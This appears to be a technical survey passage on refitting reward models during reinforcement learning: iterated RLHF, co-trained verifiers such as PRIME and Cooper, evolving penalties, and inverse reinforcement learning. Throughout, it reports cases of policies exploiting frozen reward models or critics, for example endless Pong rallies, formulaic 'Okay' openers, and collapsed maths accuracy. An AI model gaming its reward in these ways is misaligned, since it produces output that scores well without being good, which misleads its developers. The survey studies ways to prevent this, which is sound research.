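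A program can sometimes label new rollouts instead of a person. If each problem has a small, complete set of known correct solutions, the program can mark a partial solution as correct whenever it matches the start of one of them. The labels then come from a fixed dataset even though the rollouts are new.

### The first direct test

In the variant where Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training, the frozen reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, a table tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

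A likely reason is that the policy loses nearly every point early in training. Early clips contain many lost points and very few won ones, so the reward model can learn to penalize losing without learning to reward winning. If it gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, an endless rally earns 0, the highest possible total. Clips from later in training would include some won points, and refitting the reward model with labels on those clips could correct the reward.

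### Repeating the loop for a language model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of the loop on a small language model with 410 million parameters. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but here a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public simulation of RLHF. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers fitted a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters. They then trained a policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

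After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. When every round restarted the policy from its original fine-tuned version, the gold score did not collapse in the fourth round. At each KL divergence, the gold score rose from round to round, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. The gains were small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

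One variant comes close to isolating the effect of fresh rollouts by fitting each reward model only to the 1,000 comparisons from the latest round. The fourth reward model therefore learned from as many comparisons as the first and trained a policy from the same starting point. It still avoided the collapse, so the difference can't be due to the number of labels in the final fit. The whole procedure did depend on all 4,000 labels, because the earlier rounds had shaped the policy that wrote the last set of answers.

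Pooling all the comparisons worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many labels as the variant that kept only the latest ones. Drawing 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds was only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from having more labels. No variant used 4,000 labels all collected from the initial policy, so the results don't show how much of the total improvement needed fresh rollouts.

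Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. Averaging the scores of all the models so far, or averaging their parameters, did little better than using the latest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round. However, running several reward models takes more computation at every training step, while pooling adds computation only to the refit.

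Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable option. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. Long training had reduced the variety of the policy's answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with few different answers to learn from.

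Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement. But this method couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised badly, and it still performed worse than a full restart. A developer who refits the reward model after noticing a problem may therefore also have to go back to an earlier policy.

### A reward model that labels for itself

Some methods update the reward model during training without new human judgements. When a program can check the answer, it can supply the labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead let the reward model label its own training pairs. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the vectors the policy computes internally as it processes each token.

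At each training step, the policy writes several answers to every prompt. The reward model processes each answer and combines the result with the policy's hidden states for that answer, giving the hidden states more weight as training goes on. After the policy has updated, the reward model trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest for each prompt, treating them as a labelled pair under the Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term pushes the scores of answers to the same prompt further apart. Only the scoring layer and the small network that processes the hidden states change, which keeps the added computation low.

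The baselines help separate the effects of these changes. All results below use REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline. The first two columns give win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat answers, and the last gives win rates for summaries of forum posts.

| Reward model | Chat, 3-billion-parameter policy | Chat, 8-billion-parameter policy | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
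| Frozen | 26.0% | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on fixed labelled pairs, then frozen | 27.4% | 32.2% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on self-labelled pairs | 27.0% | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| With hidden states, never updated | 20.5% | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 31.2% | 38.2% | 81.6% |

On the chat tasks, R2M gained 5.2 and 8.0 percentage points over the frozen reward model, or 2.9 and 6.1 points on a version of the benchmark that corrects for answer length. More training on fixed labels helped only slightly, which the researchers suggest is because the reward model had already learned most of what it could from such data. Updating only the scoring layer also helped slightly with chat. On summaries, both of these baselines did much worse than the frozen reward model.

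The self-labelled pairs may not be the main source of the gain. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 35.7% using only the term that spreads out the scores and 36.2% using only the Bradley–Terry loss. Either loss alone was enough for most of the improvement, provided the reward model could read the hidden states. Replacing them with random noise cut the win rate to 26.4%, below that of the frozen reward model.

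It is unclear whether the reward model benefits from following the policy as it changes or only from having a second language model's representation of the answer. A baseline that used hidden states from the policy's starting checkpoint would help settle this, but none of these does. Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance suggest that spreading out the scores could also speed up training without improving the ranking.

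A reward model trained on its own labels gets no outside correction. Suppose it scores the confident wrong answer 1.3 and a short correct one 0.9. R2M would label the wrong answer the winner, and a gradient of 0.40 on each score would widen the gap between them. A correct human label would give a gradient of 0.60 on each score in the opposite direction.

Such a mistake can still disappear if the reward model ranks most other pairs correctly and what it learns from them generalizes to the misranked pair. Huang and colleagues report some evidence for this. The reward model's accuracy on held-out labelled pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 77.4% and 78.6% after training with the two policies. But those pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the test doesn't cover the answers that a trained policy uses to exploit the reward model. If the reward model scores long answers higher on almost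 all pairs, its own labels will reinforce that bias in every round.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, bring in outside judgements but get them from a language model. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t}h_j(x,y)$$

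Here $\mathcal B_t$ is the list of active penalties at training step $t$, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour that penalty $j$ describes and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts and looks for bad habits in the ones that the reward model scored above average. It can add one penalty at a time, such as one for asking several questions at once. Another pass removes duplicates from the list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new rollout against the whole list. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

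Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks that other language models scored.

| Task and reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
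| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the story scale from 0 to 100. Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

The same model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. For counselling, the researchers had two other models rescore the conversations, and both gave it a similar or larger lead. One of the five counselling criteria also rewards avoiding formulaic phrasing, which many of the penalties target directly. Leaving out that criterion reduces the lead late in training from 0.45 to about 0.29. The method also relies on the good judgement of the model that writes the penalties. For example, one penalty is for spending three or more sentences restating what the client said before asking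 a question, which a psychologist might not always object to.

The researchers then tested whether refitting the reward model could replace the penalties. They built about 15,000 new pairs from training rollouts and added them to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and the rejected answer triggered at least one. They then trained a policy on the refitted reward model without penalties. As before, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. When they ran Dynalize with the new reward model, most of the penalties it found differed from the original ones.

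The test covers a single refit, so it doesn't contradict the improvement that Wolf and colleagues found over several rounds. A language model, rather than people, decided which answers in the new pairs deserved penalties, and the preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model. That rule could have carried some of the old model's errors into the new one. The refit barely changed accuracy on the ordinary test set, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so a static test would have given little sign of whether the refit had worked.

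### What refitting costs

Short clips are quick to compare. Christiano and colleagues' labelers took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. At that speed, the 6,800 comparisons in Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule would take six to nine hours. Two long answers about medicine or law would take far longer to compare, and people would have to make new comparisons in every round.

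Delay is a separate problem. If a policy takes one training step a minute and labels take a day to come back, the labels are for a policy that is 1,440 steps out of date. Baldo and colleagues' entire training runs lasted 200 steps. Pausing training until the labels arrive keeps them current but leaves expensive hardware idle. Restarting the policy in every round, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, also means repeating its training. Four rounds with their small models took about 35 hours on one processor for each random seed, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model.

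Smaller, more frequent rounds keep the labels more recent, but each round provides fewer comparisons for correcting the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues collected more of their labels early in training, when the policy was changing fastest and the reward model had little data.

Each refit can also disrupt the policy's training. Comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores, so a new reward model might rank every answer as before but double the scores, which would double the policy's updates. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the rewards every 100,000 steps to prevent this. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because they work well when the reward changes. They also adjusted how much one of these methods explored, since a policy that has settled on one behaviour may not try others that score higher under the new reward.

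Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a performatively stable reward model. If a policy trains on such a model, and someone then refits the model to labels on that policy's rollouts, the result is the same reward model. Theory guarantees steady progress towards such a point only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the rollouts, and reinforcement learning often violates this. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and score 1.00 and 0.99. With a weak KL penalty of $\beta=0.002$, the best policy gives the first answer 99.3% of the time. If a refit swaps the scores, it gives the second answer 99.3% of the time instead. A reward model fitted only to the latest rollouts could then lose what it had learned about the first answer and overrate it again, sending the policy back and forth. Pooling old and new comparisons keeps the old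 labels in the fit.

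## Training evaluator and policy together when outcomes can be checked

If a program can grade the policy's answers, developers can refit the evaluator without waiting for human labels. The program can compare a maths answer with a known solution, or run code against tests, in the same training step in which the policy wrote the answer. Developers can then update the evaluator as often as the policy, which is called co-training. The policy writes answers, the program labels them, and the evaluator learns from the labels. The policy learns from the evaluator's scores, sometimes combined with the program's labels.

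### Why learn an evaluator when a checker exists

The simplest alternative is to use the program's result as the reward, without a learned evaluator. A co-trained evaluator takes extra computation and the policy can exploit it, so it is worth training only if it provides something the program's result doesn't.

When a rule can check outcomes, a learned evaluator could still give credit for individual steps or recognise correct answers that the rule rejects. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. Of the answers it accepted, 96% were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats. A language model with 4 billion parameters accepted 99% of the right answers, though about 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

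A verdict alone also doesn't show how to fix a wrong answer. The checking program needs an answer key or a set of tests, which a user with a new problem usually doesn't have. A learned evaluator that works without either can still choose between answers or criticise them.

### PRIME, step by step

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses co-training to get step-level credit from outcome labels. Its method, PRIME, starts with three copies of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model, which serve as the policy, the process reward model and a frozen reference. The process reward model is implicit, meaning that a token's reward depends on how much more probable the trained reward model makes it than the reference does. The reward model and the reference are identical at first, so every token starts with a reward of zero.

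Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 maths and coding problems.
2. A program grades the answers. A maths answer gets 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, while code gets the share of tests it passes.
3. The algorithm drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. This makes training steadier and gives the reward model a better balance of right and wrong answers.
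4. The reward model scores every token in the remaining answers.
5. The reward model trains on those answers and their grades. The cross-entropy loss pushes its total for each answer, passed through the sigmoid function, towards the grade.
6. The algorithm combines the token scores with the grades and updates the policy.

The last step uses an advantage for each token. For token $t$ of answer $i$, it is

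$$A_t^i=\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big]+r_o(y^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_o(y^j)$$

where $K$ is the number of answers to the problem, $r_\phi$ is the token reward, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token reward in answer $j$, and $r_o$ is the grade. Both parts use the leave-one-out baseline.

Suppose one of the four answers is right, $\gamma=1$, and the baseline for token rewards is zero. A wrong answer has two steps, treated here as tokens, and the reward model gives them 0.1 and −0.3. The grades contribute −0.33 to each step's advantage. The reward model contributes −0.2 to the first and −0.3 to the second, because each step's reward is added to the rewards of all later steps. The advantages are −0.53 and −0.63. The faulty second step gets the larger penalty, but the good first step also becomes less likely.

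Adding up token rewards also adds up their errors. If the reward model overrates each of 100 tokens by 0.01, the first token's advantage is too high by 1, as much as the grade for a right answer. Wang and colleagues describe a rival method, PURE, that transforms the step rewards so that the policy gains less from falsely high scores.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that the loss compares only a finished answer's total score with a label, but training then relies on scores for unfinished answers.

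Some other choices in PRIME made little difference. The policy normally trains on scores that the reward model gave before it was updated. Rescoring the answers after the update made the scores more accurate but left the policy's training rewards about the same. Replacing the frozen reference model with the latest policy gave similar results.

### What the PRIME experiments compared

In the paper's first version, from February 2025, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks after 240 training steps. The paper reports an average of 36.9% for a policy trained on the grades alone, and both started from 28.8%. But the grades-only policy's seven printed scores average 38.1%, which would reduce PRIME's lead from 4.1 points to 2.9. The lead also appeared late, since PRIME was still at 36.5% after 160 steps. PRIME reached 43.9% by 592 steps, but the grades-only policy's training stopped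 at 240.

Cui and colleagues also report that PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the grades-only policy's final training reward. Each PRIME step also trains a second language model, so computation falls by less than the number of steps does.

Those experiments tested whether adding token rewards helps. To test whether the reward model needs updating, the researchers first trained a separate reward model on 500,000 extra examples, with answers written by Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They then ran PRIME twice, once with this model frozen and once with it updated. In both runs, they measured the reward model's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the policy.

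The frozen reward model's accuracy started high but fell as the policy changed. When the reward model kept learning from the policy's answers, its accuracy rose and it trained a better policy. Accuracy was measured on the total score for each whole answer, so these results don't show whether the step scores also improved.

Both versions of the pre-trained model did worse than the ordinary PRIME reward model, which started from the policy's own initial weights without any reward training. The ordinary model was trained on at most 1,024 graded answers per step, or about 246,000 labels over 240 steps. The pre-trained model that kept updating received a similar number of new labels on top of its original 500,000, so the ordinary model's better result can't be explained by more labels. Cui and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model benefited from learning only on the policy's own answers,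 although the two models also started from different weights.

### Cooper and the collapse of a frozen reward model

Cooper uses co-training to compensate for the rule's tendency to reject correct answers. Its reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input. Hong and colleagues trained it on 58,700 examples where Math-Verify and a language-model judge agreed on whether the solution was correct. On the maths part of VerifyBench, a benchmark for verifiers, VerifyRM was 89.4% accurate, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

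During policy training, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem and VerifyRM scores them. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the results to update the policy.

The reward model's update needs a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. The algorithm randomly picks a solution that Math-Verify accepted. Another language model rewrites it to end with a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the new answer is wrong. VerifyRM then trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the algorithm can't construct a valid pair, it skips the update for that problem.

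Using solutions that Math-Verify rejected as wrong examples would have been risky, since 28% of the rejected solutions in the earlier test were correct. However, the wrong examples are rewritten solutions, so they never include the policy's own mistakes. If the policy produces an unusual wrong solution that VerifyRM scores highly, the update can correct that score only if VerifyRM generalises from the rewritten solutions.

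Hong and colleagues trained two small language models on 10,000 maths problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks. These are the averages of the five printed scores:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.57% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.17% | 24.80% |
| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

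The paper prints an average of 38.91% for the Qwen policy trained with the frozen reward model, which does not match that policy's five scores, and 54.93% for the starting Qwen model. The size of the collapse is also uncertain because the table puts the frozen-reward policy at 29.7% on MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, while the text describes a fall from 58% to below 52% around step 120. Both 29.7% and 52% are below the starting model's 54.6%, so the policy got worse either way.

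The frozen model's reward rose to nearly 1.0 as this happened, a clear sign of overoptimisation. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 while accuracy on MATH500 kept improving. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7% throughout co-training. A fixed benchmark therefore gave almost the same score to a reward model the policy could exploit and to one that trained it successfully.

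### The extra labels in the comparison

The collapse shows that a reward model with 89% accuracy can fail badly when frozen. It leaves unclear how much of Cooper's success came from fresh rollouts, because Cooper also got more labels. Ten passes over 10,000 problems could provide up to 100,000 new pairs, compared with the 58,700 examples in VerifyRM's original training set. Math-Verify checked both solutions in every new pair, while the frozen run got no new checks for either the policy or the reward model.

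A fairer baseline would be a frozen VerifyRM trained on the same number of checked pairs from the starting policy. Another useful baseline would keep VerifyRM frozen but add Math-Verify's result to the policy's reward. If that prevented the collapse, the policy would have needed Math-Verify's result but not an updated reward model.

The policy trained directly on Math-Verify is a closer comparison because it also receives rule checks throughout training. Cooper's lead over that policy is only 0.54 percentage points with Qwen and 0.50 with Llama. When Hong and colleagues rounded VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1, to match the rule's all-or-nothing reward, the lead with Qwen shrank to 0.38 points. They averaged eight attempts at each benchmark problem, which reduces measurement noise but not the variation between training runs. Cooper also used VerifyRM's original labels and the model that rewrote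 the solutions. A half-point gain is weak evidence that all this is worth adding to a rule that already works.

PRIME's comparison of frozen and updated reward models is less affected, because the policy's reward includes the grades in both cases. The program has already graded every answer for the policy's update, so the reward model can use the same grades without extra labelling. The updated model still learns from more labels than the frozen one, but the poor result from pre-training on 500,000 examples makes it less likely that the number of labels explains the difference.

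### Co-training on majority votes

Some co-training methods replace the answer key with the model's own votes. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model both to solve problems and to verify answers. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, and the method measures confidence by the share that agree on the most common answer.

If at least 60% of the model's answers agree, the most common answer becomes the label, and the model trains on it both as a solver and as a verifier. If between 40% and 60% agree, the model trains only as a solver. If fewer than 40% agree, the model tests up to five candidate answers, eight times each, by substituting them back into the problem. The algorithm keeps the candidates that pass more than half of their tests and uses the most common of these as the label. If none passes, it skips the problem.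 The verifier's reward penalises accepting a wrong answer more heavily than rejecting a right one.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, freezing the verifier gave worse results than updating it on all five benchmarks. On AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, the solver was right in 9.8% of attempts with the frozen verifier and 18.2% with the updated one. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 28.8% with the frozen verifier and 47.0% with the updated one. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the solver changed, while the updated verifier's fell.

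Neither run used outside labels, so the difference can't come from extra access to correct answers. But the updated verifier shares its parameters with the solver, so training it to check answers may have improved the solver directly, as well as giving it better labels. Comparing solvers trained with frozen and updated verifiers that don't share the solver's parameters would distinguish these effects.

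The votes also worked less well than the true answers. Across six benchmarks, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 42.5% for their method, compared with 45.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels.

### Step rewards for agents

Crediting individual steps should matter more when an agent takes many actions before it succeeds or fails. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts PRIME's approach to such tasks. Its method, iStar, gives a single reward to each action and the reasoning before it, instead of scoring every token separately.

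The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and an outcome checker sorts them into successes and failures. The process reward model trains on pairs of one success and one failure, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward it assigns to each attempt. Each action's reward follows the same implicit formula as in PRIME, with the latest saved version of the policy as the reference. An action gets a positive reward if the process reward model gives it a higher probability than that saved policy does. The algorithm normalises these rewards across all the steps in the group of attempts, then adds a weighted version of them to an advantage based on each attempt's final outcome.

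Like PRIME, iStar needs no labels beyond the outcomes that ordinary reinforcement learning already uses, but it doesn't sum the rewards of later steps as PRIME does.

Liu and colleagues tested agents with 7 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle. These are the success rates, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
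|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards with the leave-one-out baseline | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | Not tested |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken from identical states | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than either method's standard deviation across seeds. The researchers also picked each method's best score on the validation tasks, which can overstate the performance of a method whose scores fluctuate.

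The ablations used only one seed. Scoring tokens instead of whole actions reduced success from 89.1% to 82.0% on WebShop and from 93.0% to 89.1% on VisualSokoban. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages also did worse than combining the two afterwards. Using VisualSokoban's built-in step rewards instead of the learned ones gave only 87.5%, which suggests that the learned rewards contained useful information about strategy that the built-in ones lacked.

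None of these tests used a frozen process reward model, so they can't show how much co-training contributed. The comparison with PRIME doesn't isolate it either, since both methods update their reward models. The methods differ in their loss, reference model and how finely they assign credit.

iStar can also run without a checker. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, GPT-4o scores how well an agent achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised the score of a Llama agent from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7% of the starting scores, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%. Because the outcome labels come from a language model, the agent may learn to get higher scores without handling the situations better.

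### A frozen verifier that gives advice

Freezing an evaluator is less dangerous if its score isn't the reward. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a frozen verifier while training the policy. The verifier accepts each solution or explains what is wrong with it, and the policy tries again after a rejection. The final solution earns a reward only if it matches the known answer.

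If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the process stops and the policy gets no reward. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for fooling the verifier, whereas it would if the verifier's approval were the reward. The verifier's advice may still become less useful as the policy changes, but the reward remains correct.

A language model can find a mistake more easily when it is given a correct solution, and the researchers use this to train the verifier. One copy of the model gets both the policy's attempt and a reference solution. A second copy gets only the attempt and learns to give the same verdicts and feedback as the first. The researchers also train the second copy with reinforcement learning to judge whether each attempt is correct. They then freeze it and use it without reference solutions.

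They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter policy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. On problems that the original model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, training with the verifier's advice raised first-attempt accuracy from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The policy received no advice before these first attempts, so what it had learned was usable without the verifier. Ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of extra steps gave no improvement.

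The verifier's training uses reference solutions, which contain more information than the final answers available to ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu and Raghunathan therefore ran a version in which the policy criticised its own work and nobody trained the verifier on reference solutions. These are the results for both sets of problems combined:

| Training method | First attempt | After 20 rounds of advice and revision |
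|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the policy's own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained, frozen verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The policy's own criticism produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on the first attempt. Most of that improvement therefore came from practice at revising solutions and did not require the extra information in the reference solutions. The trained verifier helped more when it also gave advice during the test.

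Wu and Raghunathan also tested how much the advice adds to a checker. They gave an untrained policy perfect verdicts on whether its solutions needed revising. On the difficult problems, adding an untrained model's feedback raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over telling the policy only that its solution appeared to be wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

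## Inferring a reward by comparing rollouts with expert demonstrations

A program can't grade a poem or an email to a professor, but good examples of both are easy to find. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns a reward from such expert demonstrations. It looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than the policy's, trains the policy on that reward, and repeats until the expert no longer scores higher.

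Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward that scores every answer 0 makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. The maximum-entropy version of IRL assumes that the expert behaves like a policy trained with a KL penalty, giving higher-scoring answers more often but not always. Under that assumption, it selects the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Zeng and colleagues note that this reward is unique only if the score of one reference answer is already known.

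### The maximum-entropy gradient

The best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_r$, multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides the results by their sum, $Z_r(x)$. The log-probability of an expert answer $y_E$ is therefore

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_E\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y_E)}{\beta}-\log Z_r(x)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reward model's parameters, $\phi$. The gradient of $\log Z_r(x)$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r/\beta$ over the answers that $\pi_r$ gives, because each answer's share of $Z_r(x)$ is its probability under $\pi_r$. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the gradient that Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive for language models:

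$$\nabla_\phi L=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

Each update raises the scores of the expert's answers and lowers the scores of the policy's answers. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, each with its own adjustable score, that $\beta=1$, and that the policy starts as the reference model.

| Answer | Expert's share | Policy's share at the start | Gradient on the score at the start | Final score |
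|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | +0.50 | 1.25 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5% | 55% | −0.50 | −2.40 |

The gradient on each answer's score is how often the expert gives that answer minus how often the policy does. With the final scores, the policy gives the three answers in the expert's proportions, so all the gradients are zero.

This only works with fresh rollouts, because the second average is over rollouts from the best policy for the current reward, and that policy changes with every update. If the developer kept using rollouts from the initial policy, the gradients would stay at +0.50 and −0.50, and the scores of A and C would move apart indefinitely. Finding the best policy after every update would take too long, so practical methods alternate between small updates to the reward model and small updates to the policy, and use the current policy's rollouts to approximate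 the best policy's.

### GAIL and AIRL

In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. A classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy gets a higher reward for actions that the classifier classifies as the expert's. Both networks keep training on new rollouts.

If the expert gives an answer with probability $p_E$ and the policy gives it with probability $p_\pi$, the best classifier attributes it to the expert with probability $D=p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$. The reward is often the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{p_E}{p_\pi}$. In the example, the reward for answer A is 1.25 at the start, 0.15 when the policy gives A 60% of the time, and 0 at 70%. Once the policy matches the expert, the reward is 0 for every answer and no longer provides a training signal.

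That would be harmless if the classifier were perfect, but it learns from a limited number of samples. When the policy is close to the expert, the classifier's errors can outweigh the small differences that remain between them, so the policy trains mostly on noise.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2018, builds the policy's known probabilities into the classifier:

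$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $f$ is a learned function, and the log-odds are $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. These still fall to zero when the policy matches the expert, but $f$ then equals the logarithm of the expert's probability, which in the example is −0.36 for A, −1.39 for B and −3.00 for C. AIRL therefore learns a function that still ranks the answers, though it may not work as a reward for training another policy.

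### What copying the demonstrations can cost

The simpler alternative is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. For language models, it is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It needs no reward model and no rollouts, but small errors can compound.

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each state that the expert visits, and each bad step costs at most 1. A first mistake at step $t$ can lead to states that no demonstration covers, where the policy may do badly for the remaining steps. The expected cost over $H$ steps is then at most

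$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

If a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.53 in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times as many wrong steps.

The quadratic growth depends on mistakes having lasting effects. If the policy always recovers after one bad step, the expected costs are only 0.1 and 1. The growth also depends on measuring errors one step at a time. If training keeps the chance of any mistake in a whole rollout below $\delta$, the cost is at most $\delta H$.

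Interaction can remove the quadratic growth in two ways. With DAgger, the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, so the learner can practise recovering from its mistakes. This doesn't help if one mistake makes recovery impossible. IRL compares the expert's rollouts with the policy's own, without consulting the expert again. If their average rewards per step differ by at most $\varepsilon$ under every candidate reward, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon H$. The guarantee covers the true reward only if it is one of the candidates.

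It is less clear whether this matters for text. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that a language model can't usually delete a token, so the standard argument about learning to recover from mistakes doesn't obviously apply. However, a model that reasons before answering can write down a failed attempt, reject it and try another.

### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues use IRL to teach this kind of reasoning. Their demonstrations contain expert answers without the reasoning behind them. Directly raising the probability of an expert answer would require summing its probability over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is infeasible. A learned reward scores only the policy's answer, so the policy can write any reasoning.

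When the critic judged one answer at a time, the policy's rewards were very noisy. In the final method, RARO, the critic sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie, so picking has a higher expected reward than declaring a tie only if the critic would be right more than 55% of the time. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

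The same language model serves as policy and critic. Half of the critic's comparisons use answers from earlier in training. Without these older answers, the policy cycled through the same few ways of exploiting the critic, which kept losing its ability to detect them.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the policy must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. They also used DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 then judged whether the policy's poem was better than the original.

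| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
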